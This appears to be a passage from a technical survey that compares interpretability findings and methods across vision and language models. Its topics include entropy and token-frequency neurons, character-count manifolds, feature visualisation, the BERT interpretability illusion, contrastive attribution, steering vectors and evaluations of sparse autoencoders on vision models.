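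More direct measurements come from *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models. Sparse autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 use about 12 to 74 active features per token, while those for CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, use 500 or more per image patch. These counts fit the idea that text is sparser, but they depend on the autoencoders' training methods, which come from work on language. Normalising the counts shrinks the gap, and *Prisma* calls the difference an open question. The counts also need to be divided by the size of the dictionary to show how often each feature is active, which is what matters in the toy model.

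Mixed neurons were a problem in image models long before people studied them in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2013 in which single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. It also cites a study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. InceptionV1 and GPT-2 also have different architectures, so part of the gap between them may have nothing to do with text.

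Kunstner and colleagues built a version of ImageNet in which the size of the $k$th largest class is proportional to $1/k$, which would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one architecture on this version and on a balanced subset of the same size, then count the mixed neurons in each trained model. If sparsity causes superposition, the features of rare classes should share neurons more often in the model trained on the unbalanced version.

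### Neurons that lower confidence

Language models also contain parts that researchers would have no reason to look for in a balanced classifier with no training errors. Multiplying all the scores by a larger factor $\beta$ makes the predictions more confident without changing their order. Increasing $\beta$ always lowers the training loss of such a classifier, but in a context with several possible next tokens, too much confidence raises the loss. A language model therefore benefits from being able to lower $\beta$ in some contexts.

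Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that seemed to regulate the model's confidence. Its weights were among the largest in the model, even though weight decay penalizes large weights, yet it had almost no direct effect on the token scores. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the entropy of the predictions rose while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, with output weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the entropy.

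Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism behind these entropy neurons:

1. The unembedding of the smallest GPT-2 almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.
2. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these ignored directions.
3. Before the unembedding, a step called LayerNorm divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. Extra length in the ignored directions therefore shrinks the rest of the vector.
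4. All scores shrink by the same factor, which has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.

For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test while holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect went through the divisor in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

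The largest effect came from repeated text. The team gave GPT-2 100-token passages twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

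The entropy floor is one possible reason for such neurons. Another is that any model that still makes mistakes can benefit from being less confident, even if each input has only one correct answer. Training details also matter. A version of Pythia trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a more pronounced set of ignored directions than one trained without it.

ResNet-50's final layer can ignore far more directions than GPT-2's, because its input has about twice as many dimensions as there are classes. But ResNet-50 has no LayerNorm before that layer, so writing in the ignored directions would not affect the output. Vision transformers usually do have a LayerNorm there. A good place to look for entropy neurons in image models would be a vision transformer trained on soft labels, compared with a copy trained to zero error on one-hot labels.

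Other late neurons suppress particular groups of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that such neurons become common in the last few layers, after layers where most of the specialised neurons promote tokens. For instance, a neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain, which again makes sense only if the correct prediction is often a probability well below 1.

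### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that depend on unequal frequencies. Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency of token $k$ in the training text, and define a direction in the space of scores by

$$v_k=\log\pi_k-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\pi_j.$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the scores favours common tokens. If one token is 100 times as common as another, adding $\frac12 v$ raises its odds against the other tenfold. When the context gives little information about the next token, the overall token frequencies are a sensible prediction. Pythia's predictions were closer to those frequencies when the predictions had high entropy.

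In a balanced classifier, all the $\pi_k$ are equal, so $v$ is zero and there is no direction for a neuron to use. Token-frequency neurons are therefore the clearest case of a component that comes from class imbalance.

To find token-frequency neurons, the team removed neurons one at a time from the last layer while keeping the scores' component along $v$ unchanged. Keeping that component unchanged cancelled about 60% of the neuron's effect on the loss for the strongest examples in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia. In GPT-2, however, entropy neurons moved predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies more than token-frequency neurons did.

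The activity of one neuron in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model moves the predictions closer to the true token frequencies, surprisingly by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Kar found that Adam can underestimate rare tokens, which is one possible cause, though nobody has connected the two experimentally.

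### Families of features along a curve

The closest parallel to curve detectors in a language model comes from predicting line breaks, a task people do by eye. Much text on the web has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on prose they had wrapped at widths of 15 to 150 characters.

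Ten dictionary features track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The average representations for counts of 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The curve is a compromise between using 150 perpendicular directions, which would waste space, and placing all the counts on a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

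Gurnee and colleagues compare these character-count features with curve detectors. In both cases, a family of overlapping detectors represents a quantity that varies continuously, either character count or curve orientation. But orientations form a closed circle, while counts have a start, and features for higher counts respond to wider ranges. Curve detectors are also single neurons, whereas the character-count features are directions that an autoencoder found.

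Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In one prompt, the last word ended at character 42. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of that count's representation with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The circuits are also similar in that both use the ordering of the quantity they process, though their operations are quite different. Some attention heads rotate the curve for character count so that it lines up, at a certain offset, with a similar curve for line width. These heads then respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. In InceptionV1, the weights that build each curve detector are roughly rotated copies of those that build its neighbours.

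The result complicates the claim that features are the basic units, because the same representation can be described as ten features or as a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, but find that the features split the computation into more pieces than necessary. Still, the ten features are not arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features with similar hill-shaped responses to position in openly available models, so the pattern is not unique to Claude. It also found that automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.

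## Interpretability methods used on images and on text

Researchers used image classifiers to develop most of the current methods for identifying what a neuron or a direction represents. The main exception is sparse autoencoders, which became widespread on language models before researchers applied them widely to vision models. Many of the older methods use properties of images or class labels that text lacks, such as pixel values that can change by tiny amounts.

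### Inputs optimised to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation starts with a random picture $x$ and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the activation $a(x)$ of a chosen neuron:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\eta\,\nabla_x a(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the picture turns into stripes, the neuron probably detects stripes. The method needs inputs that can change gradually, as pixels can and tokens cannot. Gradient ascent can still change the vectors that represent the tokens, but it can end far from the vector of any real token, as Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020).

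One remedy is to let the input be a weighted mixture of all tokens, then gradually force the weights onto a single token. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) reports that, in a small model that combined pictures and language, this method found inputs that activated neurons more strongly than those found by searching a large body of text. The method was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started with one of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, and often could not get back to the original activation. For one neuron, the best word was "hands", but it dropped out of the mixture early, and the three word fragments left at the end barely activated the neuron. Another neuron responded to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar vectors, so the optimization had no gradient to follow.

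Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They optimised a one-word input for each of 924 BERT neurons. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. The optimised vectors did not resemble words, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the nearest one. For comparison, about half of the vocabulary has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 with "sofa". They conclude that words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential and are therefore a poor guide to what it encodes.

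That conclusion seems too strong. BERT never receives such vectors, so the high activations may only show how the network behaves on impossible inputs. Feature visualisation has a similar problem on pictures, so many researchers have looked for regularisers (extra terms that keep the optimised picture natural), but Baeumel and colleagues used none.

Later work searches over real tokens and uses a language model as the regulariser. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for 12-token prompts that excite a neuron in Pythia-12B and to which the model also assigns fairly high probability. One neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", as well as the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie for example". For equally probable text, the optimised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best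 examples in 500 million tokens of real text, on a scale where the strongest prompt reached about 10.

However, the results depended heavily on luck. Over 60 runs for this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. When Thompson and colleagues optimised prompts for random directions and kept only the reasonably probable ones, searching 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than optimisation. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can also be unrepresentative. Below an activation of about 5, the "example" neuron responded to many unrelated things.

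In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that activate 486 dictionary features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that varied in how often they are active and how many different tokens activate them, following a classification from *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task. Their method starts from text the model generates and then swaps tokens. For 70% of the features, it found an input that produced a stronger activation than an older method did, which starts from fixed prompts and chooses swaps by gradient alone.

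They also measured how much the gradient helps. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change to a pixel, but replacing a token is a large change, so the prediction can be badly wrong. Among the tokens the gradient ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to increase the activation than those further down, although the few very large increases tended to come from the top.

Three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). Adding a penalty for improbable text to the older method, to make its prompts more natural, did not significantly change the scores, while the new method raised them. But the raters had already seen a written explanation of each feature and its top examples from real text, so the scores measure whether a person can recognise a known pattern in the prompt, which is easier than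 discovering an unknown one.

### One neuron, several meanings

One simple way to study a neuron is to run the network on a large dataset and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. This works on any kind of data, but the results depend on the dataset chosen. The choice is easy for ImageNet classifiers because researchers can use the photographs the network was trained to classify, but no collection of sentences covers language as well as those photographs cover the classifier's task.

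Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. They represented each sentence by the last-layer vector of a special token that BERT places at the start. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

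On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they showed people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have confidently reached a clear interpretation that was probably wrong.

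To find out how common this is, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how each set had been chosen.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The middle row is the most damaging because a random direction has no special role in the network, yet its top sentences looked just as meaningful as a neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's representations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction come from one neighbourhood and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the same direction leads to a different neighbourhood in each. Image models had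 already shown the same problem with random directions, but the differences between collections of text make it worse.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may not be subject to the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one specific next token, and the top examples for each came from at least two kinds of text. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still pass this check if all its strongest examples came from, say, ordinary prose rather than code.

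### Explaining one output

Input attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and displays its size as a map over the image. For an image classifier, the output to explain is normally the score of the predicted class. GPT-2 produces 50,257 scores at each of up to 1,024 positions, or about 51 million scores, and several tokens may be good continuations at any position.

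Explaining a single token's score is also less useful than it sounds. In "The keys to the cabinet", the word "cabinet" makes a verb likely, so it raises the scores of "are" and "is" alike. This tells us why the model expects a verb but not why it chose the plural. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) therefore explains the difference between a target token $t$ and an alternative $f$, called the foil:

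$$S(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}(s_t-s_f)\big\|_1,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th input token, $s_t$ and $s_f$ are the two scores, and the norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. Suppose for simplicity that each word enters the model as a single number, and that the gradients are as follows.

| Word | Gradient of the score of "are" | Gradient of the score of "is" | Contrastive attribution |
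|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| to | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| cabinet | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Ordinary attribution for "are" ranks "cabinet" first. Contrastive attribution picks out "keys", which is what makes the verb plural.

The contrast also has a mathematical justification. Under the softmax, $s_t-s_f=\log(p_t/p_f)$, so it explains the odds of one token against the other. The contrast correctly gives zero attribution to an input that raises every score by the same amount, since such an input changes no probability, even though the gradient of a single score would be nonzero. This also applies to image classifiers with a softmax.

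The norm in the formula removes the sign, so exchanging target and foil gives exactly the same numbers. The result therefore shows which words matter to the choice between "are" and "is", but not which verb each word favours. A signed measure, such as the inner product of the gradient with the token's own vector, can show this. The result also depends on the foil. With "rusted" as the foil, "keys" might matter for a different reason.

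An attribution map can look plausible and still be wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks for image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. An attribution method that explains what the network has learned should give a different map in both cases. Some popular methods gave nearly the same map even after most layers had been randomised, because they mainly traced the edges of objects, which people mistook for an explanation.

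Both checks make sense for language models, since neither depends on pixels. The textual equivalent of an edge detector would be a method that always highlights nouns or rare words. Its results would look convincing on most sentences, including the one above, but it would highlight the same words in an untrained transformer, which would reveal the flaw. Shuffling the labels is harder to adapt to text because a language model's labels are also its inputs. Researchers would have to shuffle only the tokens to be predicted and leave the contexts intact.

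### Concept directions, probes and steering

Attribution works with pixels or tokens, but people often want to ask about a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for this in 2018. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate their representations in some layer. The vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of the zebra score $s$ to stripes is then

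$$\nabla_h s\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score rises as the representation $h$ moves in the direction of the concept. The method reports the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive.

The linear classifier is the same tool as the linear probes used on language models. Steering instead adds the vector, scaled as $\alpha v$, to the representation and lets the model continue. At the last layer, this changes the log-odds between tokens $a$ and $b$ by $\alpha\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot v$, so if $(w_a-w_b)\cdot v=0.5$ and $\alpha=4$, the odds in favour of $a$ rise by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the change, and the only way to learn its effect is to run the model.

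In an early attempt on BERT, Bäuerle and Wexler trained linear classifiers to tell "he" from "she", shifted the activations at a pronoun's position along the resulting vector, and searched for the sentence that best matched the changed activations. In one case, "her" became "his" elsewhere in the sentence, where they had not shifted the activations. They did not find stronger signs of bias, such as a change to the word "baseball", and the results were hard to reproduce.

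A direction found this way may not represent any concept, especially when there are few examples. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any $d+1$ points in general position, whatever their labels. With BERT's 768 dimensions, it can therefore split 769 sentences into two arbitrary groups without error. The original method guarded against this by repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the concept. The same idea was applied to text, using shuffled labels for probes and random directions in the study of neuron 221. For steering, the matching control is a random vector of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes.

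Text also needs a control that was less pressing for classifiers of one fixed dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues ordered sentences along each neuron's direction and checked which tokens became steadily more or less frequent. This happened for 27% of the pairs of neuron and token in the novels and for 23% in the question-answering passages. In only 5.9% did the token's frequency change in the same direction in both datasets. If the two datasets had nothing in common, about 3.1% would have agreed by chance. So some directions do keep their meaning from one kind of text to another, but most apparent ones do not, and a researcher should test a concept vector on text unlike the text that produced it. (Token frequency needs its own control, because rare tokens can share a direction whatever they mean.)

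### Sparse autoencoders move to vision

The methods so far test a neuron or direction that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder produces a whole dictionary of directions without being told what to look for. In its basic form, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Nothing in the formula refers to tokens, so it applies to vision models unchanged.

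The resulting dictionaries are less sparse, though. In *Prisma*, the CLIP dictionaries need 500 or more of their 49,152 features (about 1%) to be active per patch to reconstruct about as well as GPT-2's do with far fewer per token. With a limit of 64 or 128 active features, some features still responded to several unrelated things. In an extreme case, a dictionary for the image generator Kandinsky has 122,631 active features for a single vector summarising the picture. People have still used it successfully to steer what the generator draws.

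Replacing a representation with its imperfect reconstruction lowered the loss in some layers of CLIP and of another image model, DINO, although it ought to make a model worse. *Prisma* suggests that the dictionary removes noise. Another possibility is that a dictionary trained on ImageNet mainly keeps what distinguishes ImageNet photographs.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report a related result in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either a model's own representations or its dictionary features. Using the features raised accuracy from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP and from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2, but lowered it from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet. They offer a similar explanation, that the ResNet was trained only on ImageNet, so its representations were presumably already specialised. On artistic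 renditions of the same classes, using the features lowered accuracy for all three models, by almost nine percentage points for DINOv2.

### How interpretable are vision dictionaries?

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, so researchers can test features without asking anyone to name them. For each feature, Olson and colleagues found the narrowest WordNet concept covering all the classes that activate it, then calculated what share of that concept's classes the feature responds to. A feature for whales should respond to every class of whale and to nothing else. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 dictionary features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units. The dictionary is clearly better than chance, but only about one in a thousand of its features scored that high. The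 measure also favors features that respond to a single class, because they score 1 automatically.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with human labels for pictures of birds and everyday scenes. For each label, such as a spotted breast, they found up to three features that together best predicted it. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a picture and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected.

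Their baselines adapt the randomisation checks used for attribution. With an untrained autoencoder or random activations, the matching score dropped clearly and the score for edited pictures fell to nearly zero. A common measure of whether features have a single meaning hardly changed, and one based on nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A researcher relying on those two measures could therefore have published results about a dictionary that had learned nothing.

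The trained dictionaries performed much worse than linear probes trained directly on the labels, so much of the information was in the representations but not in individual features. With one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels more closely, but their features responded less reliably to the edited pictures. The matching method may explain part of the gap between the dictionaries and the probes. Klotz and colleagues count a label as present if *any* of its matched features is active, which can recover a concept split into subtypes but not one that requires two features together, such as stripes and a belly.

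In the other large test of 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a score used on language models to images. On text, a language model reads examples of a feature's activity and writes an explanation, which a model then uses to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For images, the researchers divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. They tested three types of autoencoder on three image models and three datasets.

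| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active | Variance reconstructed | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 93 to 99% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Fixed number of active features | 20% | 90 to 99% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 89 to 99% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Shuffling the captions reduced a score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the explanations depend on what the pictures show. In a survey with 16 participants, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, but this is based on only 14 pictures and two features, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87.

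Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction does not make features interpretable, and that measures of interpretability mostly disagree. The table supports the first conclusion, but it is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general, because a dictionary with half of its features active is hardly sparse. The only truly sparse type scored highest in most settings. The scores also compare well with the roughly 0.15 that Chiaburu and colleagues quote for text, but the text scores came from other models and procedures, so the comparison does not show that image features are easier to explain. A low score can have several causes. For example, the captioner may have missed the detail that activates the feature.

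### Features without names

The need for captions reflects a more basic difference between pictures and text. Text consists of words, which already divide the world into concepts, so a feature that responds to a word or topic comes with a name. For image classifiers, the labels can suggest names. In a network that sorts breeds of dog, for example, "floppy ears" is an obvious candidate. An image model trained without labels has neither words nor labels to name its features. Its patches do not belong to a fixed vocabulary, as *Prisma* notes, and many of the regularities in a picture, such as the way light falls on a curved surface, have no everyday name. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a nameable feature can be ambiguous. One that responds to a running dog might represent dogs, a breed or the running.

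On this view, a low explanation score may show only that language lacks a word for a consistent feature. The argument is plausible, but people could use it to excuse any feature that nobody understands. The edited pictures of Klotz and colleagues suggest a fairer test. If a feature has a consistent meaning, people should be able to predict which changes will switch it off, even if they can only point to examples of it. Having words readily available also carries risks, as with neuron 221, which was easily given three names.

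Kravets and colleagues labelled visual features with names already given to text features. In models that answer questions about pictures, a small linear layer converts the image model's output into vectors that a language model takes as input. They trained this layer with an additional penalty so that a dictionary already trained and labelled on text could reconstruct the converted vectors. The labels of the most active features then matched something in the picture about three times as often as without the penalty.

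How often a label also appeared in the right place depended on the image model. With the smallest language model tested, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within that object 93% of the time for DINOv2 but 20% for CLIP, which learns to match whole pictures with whole captions. With DINOv2, subtracting an object's text direction at the correct patches could make the language model leave that object out of its description of the scene.

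The method shows how a language model processes an image, which is not quite the same as what the image model represents. The penalty pushes visual information into directions that text already uses, which leaves no direction for a visual feature with no counterpart in words. Without the penalty, the converted vectors came to fit the text dictionary in the later layers of Gemma but not in Llama 3.1.
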